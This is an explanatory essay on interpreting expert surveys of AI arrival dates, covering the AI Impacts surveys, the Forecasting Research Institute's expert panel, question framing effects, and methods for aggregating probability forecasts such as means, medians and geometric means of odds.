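# How forecasters should weigh expert surveys when estimating AI arrival dates

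## What an expert survey says about arrival dates, and what it means to differ from it

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do all or nearly all of the work that people do. No settled theory predicts this date, so the forecasts rest on judgement. They come from surveys of researchers in the field, panels recruited by forecasting organisations, and models and estimates published by individual analysts. Anyone who forms a view will eventually find that many experts disagree with it, and will have to decide how much weight to give that disagreement.

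The published dates differ widely. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them when to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a panel survey from spring 2026, gives the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, as the institute defines it) as 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

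The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts much earlier dates. Its forecasters focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland, a member of the group, used to expect this in about 2030. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the likely date to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

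Surveys of this kind go back to 1972, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Every combined forecast fell after 2030, most of them between 2035 and 2050. Four groups of experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013, for example, put the date for even odds somewhere between 2040 and 2050. From 2016 the dates moved later. The 352 researchers who answered AI Impacts' first survey that year gave HLMI even odds by 2061. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues got 2060 from a new sample of about 290, for a slightly easier milestone (machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks). They also resurveyed people from 2016, and the 49 whose answers they could match had moved from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a group that may be chance. The AI Impacts figure was nearly unchanged in 2022, at 2060, but it then fell by 18 years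 in about two and a half, first to 2047 in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and then to 2042 in the 2024 round.

### One forecaster's uncertainty and a group's disagreement

A forecaster can express uncertainty about when the milestone will arrive by giving, for every year, the probability that it will have arrived by then. These probabilities form an arrival-date distribution, which appears on a chart as a curve that climbs from near zero today. The curve crosses 50% at the median year, and 25% and 75% at the quartiles. An 80% credible interval runs from the year the curve crosses 10% to the year it crosses 90%. Here are three invented experts, all writing at the end of 2026.

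| Expert | Chance by end of 2031 | 10% by | 25% by | 50% by (median year) | 75% by | 90% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 20% | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 | 2055 | 2085 |
| Ben | 2% | 2035 | 2037 | 2040 | 2044 | 2050 |
| Chloe | 5% | 2036 | 2045 | 2060 | 2085 | 2120 |

Ana thinks AI is ten times as likely to arrive in the next five years as Ben does, even though they have the same median year and a news story would probably report them as agreeing. For someone deciding whether to prepare now, Ben's forecast is much closer to Chloe's than to Ana's, although Chloe's median is two decades later than his.

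The spread of opinion is the range that different experts' answers cover. The three medians run from 2040 to 2060, a spread of 20 years. Ana's own 80% interval is 56 years wide. If Ben and Chloe had simply copied Ana's row, the spread of opinion would be zero and each of the three would still be unsure across 56 years. Agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that the experts are confident. The reverse also happens: three people can each be quite sure of a date and sit decades apart. (The word "quartile" invites confusion here, since writers use it both for points on one person's curve and for the middle half of a group's answers.)

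Published charts often show another band, such as the 95% confidence interval that Grace and colleagues draw around their combined curve. This interval measures how precisely the sample estimates the average respondent's view. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which they warn reflects the larger sample rather than converging opinions. Readers who mistake this band for the experts' uncertainty about HLMI will think the experts are far more certain than they are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of responses for the headline result, and rates that change as high-impact and very likely to be an improvement.

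A group's median year also depends on the method used to combine the answers. The middle of the three medians above is 2040. Averaging the three probabilities year by year instead gives only about 39% for 2040, because Chloe gives that year roughly 17%, and the average passes 50% around 2044. With the real answers from 2016, averaging the probabilities gives 2061, while the rule that Zhang and colleagues prefer, which takes the median of the numbers that describe each respondent's curve, gives 2058.

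Those curves are partly a construction, because each respondent gives only three points and the analysts fit a smooth curve through them. Zhang and colleagues defend this because a curve assigns a probability to every date, so an event that arrives a week after some deadline does not count as a complete miss. The drawback is that the usual choice, a gamma curve, always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI will never come, which some respondents may hold. The far end of a survey's distribution therefore deserves less trust than its middle.

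### Why the late side is longer

Ana puts half her probability into the 14 years up to 2040, and the other half extends past 2085. Most arrival-date distributions have a long right tail like this, because the milestone can't arrive before today but has no latest possible date. Uncertainty about the pace of progress also lengthens the tail. If ten years of work remain at the expected pace, the wait is five years at double that pace and twenty at half of it, so being wrong by a factor of two moves the date either five years earlier or ten years later. A war, a chip shortage or a missing idea could each add decades, while good luck can take at most ten years off a ten-year forecast.

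Even forecasters with early median dates can have a very long tail of later dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland's updated model of May 2025 gave a median of 2029 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. The interval extends three years before the median and 23 years after it.

In a distribution with this shape, the most likely year usually comes before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* around the year they thought most likely, and many readers took 2027 as their central estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that their medians had been somewhat later. When one person's most likely year differs from a survey's median, part of the apparent disagreement can come from comparing two different statistics.

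### Estimates before and after listening to others

Suppose Ben now learns of a survey with a median year of 2060. His independent estimate, based only on his own evidence and reasoning, is still 2040, but he respects the respondents and, on reflection, would bet on 2046. That second figure is his all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to other people's views. The change from 2040 to 2046 is called deference, because he made it knowing only that the respondents expect a later date, without hearing an argument for one. If a respondent had shown him a mistake in his reasoning, his independent estimate would have changed.

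Forecasters do defer to others in practice. For example, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lengthens one input to his forecast partly out of deference to researchers he respects. But the term "all-things-considered" doesn't always imply deference. The AI Futures Project uses it for forecasts that add influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics to its models, which a forecaster can do without deferring to anyone.

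The distinction between independent and all-things-considered estimates matters because of double counting. If Ana and Ben both move their dates towards the same survey, and Chloe then averages their published dates with the survey's, she counts the survey three times. Forecasters want independent estimates when learning from other people, even though they want to base their own decisions on an all-things-considered estimate. If a question asks only for a year, the answer doesn't show which kind of estimate the respondent is giving.

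### Four grounds for a different date

A forecaster's independent estimate may be far from a survey's for several reasons. The forecaster and the respondents may be answering different questions, or the survey's answers may be out of date. The forecaster may have evidence or reasoning that the respondents lack, or the respondents may be poor at forecasting AI arrival dates. Any of these reasons can support a later date as well as an earlier one, and each needs a different kind of evidence to establish it.

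To show that the question differed, a forecaster has to give a date for the survey's own milestone and see whether the gap shrinks. An AI that can replace the researchers at an AI company need not be able to wire a house, and HLMI covers every task. One person could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and HLMI in 2042. Wording can do a great deal: in the 2024 survey the date for full automation of labor, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, was 2098, as Portfolio reports, 56 years after HLMI, although Grace and colleagues consider the two milestones quite similar. Still, definitions probably do not account for everything. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI 10% by 2027. Manual work would have to explain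 most of that difference. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different views even when definitions match. (Theirs is a review by the research organisation RAND, with text that language models largely drafted and people checked.)

To argue that a survey is stale, a forecaster needs to identify a later event that would have surprised the respondents and changed their answers. Age alone is suggestive. The answers behind the 2042 figure were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 shows how fast such answers can change. The main recent candidate for such an event is a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that the AI company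 Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts had assigned a probability of under 4% to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the project's forecasters now infer from the report. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and other news points the opposite way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks its systems complete grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. The more recent of the two surveys, the spring 2026 panel, also has the later arrival date, which counts against the staleness argument, though its members answered a different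 question.

A forecaster's median arrival date should move later as years pass without the milestone, even if her reasoning stays the same. If Ana had put 20% on the milestone arriving by the end of 2031 and it has not arrived by then, she must drop that 20%, and her median moves from 2040 to about 2046.

A forecaster who claims better evidence or reasoning than the survey respondents has to say what they lacked and why it would have changed their answers. Some people do have private information, such as the four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but most outsiders who changed their dates afterwards had METR's conclusions and not the redacted data. More often, the forecaster claims to interpret the evidence better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can agree about how AI systems will score on benchmarks and disagree about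 what the scores imply. It gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. In such a case, neither person has a fact that the other lacks, and the respondents may have already considered the argument and found it weak. The forecaster also has to ask what the respondents know that he does not, such as how the problems in their own subfield look up close.

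The remaining objection is that the respondents forecast badly. Grace and colleagues partly concede this, describing their respondents as experts in AI research and not in AI forecasting. To prove it, a critic would have to show that the respondents did poorly on comparable questions and that the proposed replacements did better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over 18 months AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) underestimated it more. But Epoch AI found that people expecting HLMI by 2030 and people expecting it later did about equally well at predicting 2025, so a year of near-term scores did little to separate the two groups. A poor record also does not by itself favour any other date. Unless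 the errors run consistently in one direction, and there is reason to think they will do so over decades as well as months, a poor record justifies a wider distribution around the survey's date, with more probability on both early and late years.

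## The AI Impacts survey: the same answers give medians from 2047 to 2116

The 2023 AI Impacts survey yielded a median year of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), although the two milestones are nearly the same on paper. A forecaster who expects both around 2080 is 33 years later than the experts or 36 years earlier, depending on which median she uses for comparison. Analysts computed both medians from the raw answers, and they could reasonably have made different choices at several steps.

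### From 2,778 questionnaires to one curve

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published in the past year at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They contacted around 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace, the survey's lead, wrote in October 2025 in reply to critics. Of these, 2,778 answered, compared with 738 in 2022, when the team invited researchers from only two of the venues. To keep the questionnaire short, the team asked most questions of only a random subset of respondents, so 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

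For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In one form of the question, the median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's points, then took the unweighted average of all the probabilities for each calendar year. The combined HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The FAOL curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116.

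For both milestones, respondents were told to think about what machines could do, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Their answers are therefore not forecasts of mass unemployment or of the year in which hospitals will replace their surgeons.

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for its 2024 round (published in September 2026, with medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL) and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10%. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 answers remained. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Portfolio also reports that the median expert on a different panel expects much less progress than the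 heads of those companies do. If the companies' researchers agree with their bosses, a fuller sample would have produced earlier dates. But the bosses have a commercial incentive to be optimistic, and their staff may not share that optimism.

### Tasks or occupations

An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones. So, as Grace and colleagues point out, a world with HLMI either has FAOL already or seems close to it. Yet respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, and respondents to the 2024 survey put it 56 years after.

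The gap in years has shrunk lately, but only because both dates have come closer. Counting from the year of each survey, respondents in 2022 expected to wait 38 years for HLMI and 142 for FAOL. In 2023 the waits were 24 and 93 years, and in 2024 they were 18 and 74. The second wait is about four times the first every time. Researchers roughly halved both estimates in two years while the ratio between them hardly moved, which looks more like a stable habit in how people respond to the two wordings than like a set of considered views about particular jobs. (A firm belief that the last occupations take four times as long would look the same, but it is hard to square with the definitions.)

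Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the HLMI questions included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who expect a war or a ban had reason to give later dates for FAOL. Before the FAOL question, respondents also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. They may also have read "automation" as adoption, contrary to the instructions, or have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

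The write-in answers are some evidence against the idea about physical work, since respondents who thought mainly of plumbers and electricians would have named different occupations. Respondents most often listed "Computer and Mathematical" occupations among the last to be automated, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, managers and the arts made up the rest of the top five.

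One remedy is to treat the two questions as two wordings of the same question and pool the answers. Tom Adamczewski does this in his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, giving each wording equal weight. He does so partly because readers will remember one number whatever analysts do, and will pick the one that suits them if offered two. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, 7 reported either date. All 7 gave the HLMI date, and 6 gave only that date. The "expert view" that readers see is therefore mostly the earlier one, which makes people with very early dates look closer to the experts than they might be, and people with late dates look further away.

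However, if the FAOL respondents were thinking about adoption, pooling their answers with the others distorts a forecast about feasibility. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

### Years first or probabilities first

AI Impacts also split its sample by answer format. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until the probability of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability of arrival within a set number of years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI; 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). The combined curve for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group, although a respondent with one settled distribution of arrival dates would give points on the same curve in either format.

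The raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates, show both framing effects. The outer columns give the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
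| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The typical respondent in the first row gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The typical respondent in the second row gives it a 30% chance over the same period, and the one in the last row gives FAOL a 2% chance. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference in expertise can't explain the fall from 50% to 2%.

The question format also affects answers about single occupations, not just about all human work. For retail salespeople, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. In the other format, only about 15% of respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or later.

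Grace and colleagues don't know which format produces more accurate forecasts, so they sensibly weight the two equally. The resulting median of 2047 is a compromise between one group whose median is about 2040 and another whose median is about 2057. People who publish their own timelines usually state a median year, which is effectively an answer in the fixed-probabilities format, so 2040 is the fairer comparison for them. Measured against 2040, a forecaster with a median of 2030 is 10 years from the experts instead of 17, and one with a median of 2070 is 30 years away instead of 23. Before looking at any survey, a forecaster can also write down her own answers in both formats. If her two answers differ by 15 years, a 15-year gap between her forecast and the survey result is weak evidence that she and the experts disagree.

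Framing can't account for the fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, because even the fixed-years group's 34 years is shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical from round to round, so any distortion from the wording should be similar each time, and forecasters should trust a change between rounds more than the level in any one round. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the expected dates for 32 narrower tasks that also appeared in 2022 moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The change in the HLMI date therefore did not come from respondents revising their dates for particular tasks.

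### Mean, median and the geometric mean of odds

An analyst can aggregate the hundreds of individual curves by fixing a year and combining the probabilities, or by fixing a probability and combining the years. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few respondents typed enormous numbers and nobody could balance them by typing a date in the past. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI is 1,310 years, although the median is 20, and the mean for FAOL is about 784,000 years. Capping the answers doesn't solve the problem. In the survey of four expert groups from 2012 and 2013, respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never", and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives an overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance of the survey's milestone, against a mean of 2081.

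Grace and colleagues therefore average the probabilities at each year. The drawback, as Adamczewski explains, is that the average barely changes when a low answer becomes much lower. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10% for some year. The mean is 5.5%. If the first expert instead says 0.1%, a tenth of her original answer, the mean falls only to 5.05%.

The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the root (the square root for two experts, the cube root for three). A 1% chance is odds of 99 to 1 against, and 10% is 9 to 1 against. The square root of 99 times 9 is about 30, and odds of 30 to 1 against correspond to 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead of 1%, her odds become 999 to 1 against, and the combined odds become about 95 to 1 against, or 1.0%. This sensitivity is appropriate if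 she has good grounds for so much doubt, but if she picked a small number to mean "very unlikely", it gives a careless answer great influence.

The geometric mean of odds fails when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%. A 0% answer has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero, so a single such answer sets the group's forecast to 0%. A single 100% answer has infinite odds and sets the forecast to 100%. If the group contains both, the result is undefined. Such answers are common in this survey. The median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%, and more than a quarter of the fixed-years respondents gave 100% for the automation of retail salespeople by 2073. In her AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says it wouldn't surprise her if many 0% and 1% answers to a different question, on human extinction, really stood for tiny fractions of a percent. Replacing those answers with the fractions would not change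 a median and would barely change a mean, but it would greatly change a geometric mean of odds.

An analyst can make the geometric mean of odds usable by capping the answers, for instance by raising everything below 1% to 1% and lowering everything above 99% to 99%. The choice of cap then largely determines the result, so Adamczewski doesn't use this method for his headline. He does use it to assess the ordinary mean of probabilities. For both HLMI and FAOL, the two methods give roughly the same result when he caps the answers at 10% and 90% before taking the geometric mean of odds, so averaging probabilities discounts extreme views about as much as those caps do. He considers this excessive because half the respondents were explicitly giving dates for 10% and 90%.

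The median is the middle expert's probability at each year. If a third expert at 60% joins the two above, the median is 10% whether the lowest answer is 1% or 0.1%. Extreme answers affect the median even less than they affect the mean, but the median also fails to reflect large minorities. If eight out of ten experts give an early year 1% and the other two give it 90%, the mean is about 19% and the median is 1%. If six of them give a later year 99% and the other four give it 5%, the mean is about 61% and the median is 99%. A median curve therefore starts lower, climbs more steeply and finishes higher than a mean curve from the same answers, which makes the group look more confident. The FAOL answers come close to this pattern. For 2080 and 2100, they cluster near 0% and near 100%, with no typical expert in between.

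Adamczewski settled on the median anyway. The only reason he gives is that it is convenient, because the result is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. His preferred curve also pools HLMI and FAOL, and compares with the older method as follows.

| Answers | Combining rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
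| FAOL | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His own run of the older method puts the FAOL median at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The estimate moves from 2047 to 2073 because of two changes, using a median curve and adding the FAOL answers, so 2073 should not be read as a correction of 2047. The raw answers let us roughly separate the two effects. Half the fixed-probabilities respondents gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 20 years, and half the fixed-years respondents gave it even odds within 40, so a median curve for HLMI alone must cross 50% somewhere between 2043 and 2063. The remaining ten years or more come from adding the FAOL answers. Someone who thinks HLMI is the clearer question therefore has little reason to adopt 2073.

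The median pulls in the tails, as the 80% column shows. Under the old method, the 20–80% interval is 79 years wide for HLMI and 792 years wide for FAOL. When Adamczewski pools them under the new method, it is only 55 years wide. Combining two sets of answers that lie decades apart should not make a forecast more certain. He rates the switch to the median as having a high impact on the numbers, but his confidence that it improves them as "very low", so a forecaster can prefer the mean without contradicting his analysis. He more firmly recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single median year.

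The choice of fitted curve has much less effect, although individual fits can be bad. Two numbers determine the shape of a gamma curve, so it can't generally pass through three points. The fitting method that Grace and colleagues used sometimes matches two points closely and misses the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits are extremely poor by Adamczewski's informal count. He replaced them with curves of his own design that pass through all three points, and the combined curve hardly changed. He suspects that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones, but he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

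### Three bands around the curve

Suppose two forecasters are writing just after the 2023 survey. Dana gives HLMI even odds by 2030, and Emil gives it even odds by 2073. A critic could say that either date lies "outside the experts' range", but whether that is true depends on which range the critic means.

The narrowest band is the 95% confidence interval that Grace and colleagues draw around the average. They compute it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the same size from the actual respondents, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and recomputing the combined curve each time. The gap between the band's edges contains 95% of these curves. With 1,714 respondents, the band stays close to the average curve, and Dana and Emil are almost certainly both outside it. This shows only that they disagree with the average respondent, which they already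 knew.

The critic needs to look at the spread of opinion to tell whether Dana and Emil are unusual. In the fixed-probabilities format, 15% of respondents gave even odds of HLMI within 7 years, by Dana's date of 2030, and 15% put even odds 50 or more years away, at Emil's date of 2073 or later. So about one researcher in seven gave a date at least as early as Dana's, and about as many gave one at least as late as Emil's. Adamczewski's pooled chart shows the middle half of the experts, whose probabilities range from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He chose the middle half because a wider band would have been uninformative, and the band that holds 95% of the individual curves covers almost the entire plot.

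A dissenter whose date is decades from the median can therefore truthfully say that it lies well inside the spread of opinion. This helps rebut the charge of being a crank, but it does little to support the date itself. Dana can't cite the spread as support for 2030, because Emil can equally cite it for 2073. Adamczewski also concedes that part of the spread comes from the question formats, and that purists may prefer to call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. Some of the researchers who seem to agree with Dana might have agreed with Emil if they had been assigned the other questionnaire.

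Respondents seem to lack a clear sense of how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them to compare their own view of HLMI's arrival date with that of a typical researcher in the field. Only 10% thought the two views were far apart, while 46% reported moderate disagreement and 44% reported little, even though three in ten answers in the group fall outside the range from 7 to 50 years. Perhaps AI researchers consider large differences moderate, or perhaps many of them don't know what their colleagues think.

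The remaining band is the interval of the combined curve, such as 2031 to 2110, the years over which the HLMI curve climbs from 20% to 80%. It describes the pooled forecast's uncertainty about the date. Saying that HLMI might well arrive by 2031 is consistent with the pooled forecast, which gives that a 20% chance. Dana disagrees with the forecast because she puts the chance by 2031 above 50%, so she needs evidence strong enough to turn odds of 4 to 1 against into better than even. Emil can state his disagreement in the same way, for example by giving HLMI a 15% chance by 2047, where the pooled forecast gives 50%.

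When the combining rule is the mean, this interval can be wide because individual experts are unsure, because confident experts disagree, or both. The combined curve alone doesn't show which. For example, if one expert is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2080, their averaged curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and to 100% in 2080, so the interval is very wide even though neither expert has any doubt.

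### Who answered, and how far to trust them

Critics of the survey have focused on who took part. Grace's reply in the AI Impacts FAQ refutes some critics' suspicion that many respondents skipped questions or gave up when they saw what the survey was about. Some questions have few answers because they were shown to a random subset of respondents, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the number of years until machines can do the job of an AI researcher. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the last page.

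The response rate, 15% in 2023, is a harder problem. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. She also notes that a survey of AI researchers of similar size in 2025 had a rate of 4%. So 15% is ordinary, but that doesn't show that the 85% who didn't respond would have given the same dates. The team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offering payment and sending many reminders. It then looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't answered. Grace and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper that most groups responded at similar rates.

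Women were an exception, responding at about two-thirds of the general rate, though they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were another. They responded at 84% of the general rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the HLMI date earlier, though probably not by much. This slightly supports forecasts of early arrival, and it is a rare case in which anyone has measured both the size and direction of a sampling bias.

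Another complaint is that people who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Grace thinks this is probably true but that there are too few of them to matter, since only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her best test excludes everyone who had given those impacts more than a little thought, and the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster is 5% with or without them. This is a strong defence of the extinction figure but a weaker one of the arrival dates, because two groups can agree about how dangerous a technology is and still disagree by decades about when it will come. Anyone who argues from the HLMI median needs the same test on the HLMI answers.

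A more basic criticism is that AI researchers have no sound technical basis for dating HLMI, so surveying thousands of them only collects guesses. Grace largely accepts this, but she argues that policy already depends on someone's guesses, and that those of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. She would treat the dates as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful analysis, and she doesn't think anyone should act on the exact numbers. Her view offers some encouragement to forecasters who have done their own careful analysis.

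When asked about the survey's most serious weaknesses, Grace lists the experts' inconsistency first. The main evidence is the framing effects, but the task forecasts also seem inconsistent. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years to do every task better than human workers. A machine could outdo every mathematician and still leave those problems unsolved, but that is a strange thing to expect. Grace adds that the answers differ so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, but leaves open whether the group as a whole is accurate.

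There is an arithmetical reason to prefer the group's forecast to a typical expert's, at least when the group's forecast is an average of probabilities. Suppose three experts give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80%, which average 40%, and each forecast is penalised by the square of its distance from the outcome. If the event occurs, the experts' mean penalty is 0.447 and the average forecast's is 0.36. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.247 and 0.16. The difference is 0.087 in both cases, which equals the variance of the three answers. The same identity holds for any number of experts, so the average forecast's advantage over a typical expert grows as they disagree more. A dissenter with no evidence that she forecasts better than the typical respondent should therefore expect to do worse than the average forecast, even if her date is well within the range of answers. However, if most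 respondents err in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the shared error, and only a record of resolved forecasts could reveal it.

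## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and Metaculus: how much of the gap is definition

When two organisations publish different dates, they have usually asked different people about different milestones and collected the answers in different forms. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In late October, users of the public forecasting platform Metaculus gave even odds of "the first general AI system" by November 2030. Definitions account for some of the 20-year gap. But other differences between the questions make the two groups look closer than they are, and a forecaster who corrects only for the differences that suit them will misjudge the gap.

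### Who sits on the panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute chose prominent people policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists. Of the 339 experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. Only 20 of the industry members work for one of five leading AI companies.

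Unlike AI Impacts, which used a mass mailing, the institute chose panelists whose opinions it thought mattered. A different mix of panelists would probably have produced similar forecasts, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences in the first three rounds between the four groups, which include economists and company staff. The panelists also take some care, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey and writing out their reasons.

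The institute asks about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

### A median that assumes AGI arrives

The institute asked its AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens at all.

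The definition is demanding. AGI has to be a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each one, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the results describes the milestone differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone comparing a date with the panel's should use the full version.)

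According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, not disagreement between experts. On the questions from the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. If the AGI answers divide in the same way, a distribution that included both would have about twice the variance, and its middle half would cover roughly 37 years instead of 26.

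A median of 2050 "if AGI arrives before 2100" implies a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%, because the experts also gave a 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% removes the condition.

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assuming agreement before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Without that assumption | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

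The second row reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts the unconditional median at about 2057, some seven years later than the published one. The lower quartile moves less, from 2039 to about 2042. The upper quartile moves much more, because 75% is close to the 80% that the curve reaches in 2100. If the last 20 points are spread evenly between 2065 and 2100, the curve reaches 75% in about 2091.

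The multiplication is exact for one person, but only approximate for a group's medians. Suppose three experts give AGI a 99%, an 80% and a 40% chance before 2100. Assuming it does come, one of them gives 80% for its arrival by 2050, another gives 50% and another 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. The true median depends on who gave which answers:

| Expert at 99% | Expert at 80% | Expert at 40% | Their unconditional chances by 2050 | Median |
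| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 79%, 40%, 8% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 50%, 16%, 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 50%, 64%, 8% | 50% |

In the first row, the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems the most natural pattern, and it makes the shortcut exact. The actual panel presumably follows it only loosely, so the 2057 figure could be several years too early or too late. The institute could remove this error by multiplying each expert's own numbers before taking the median.

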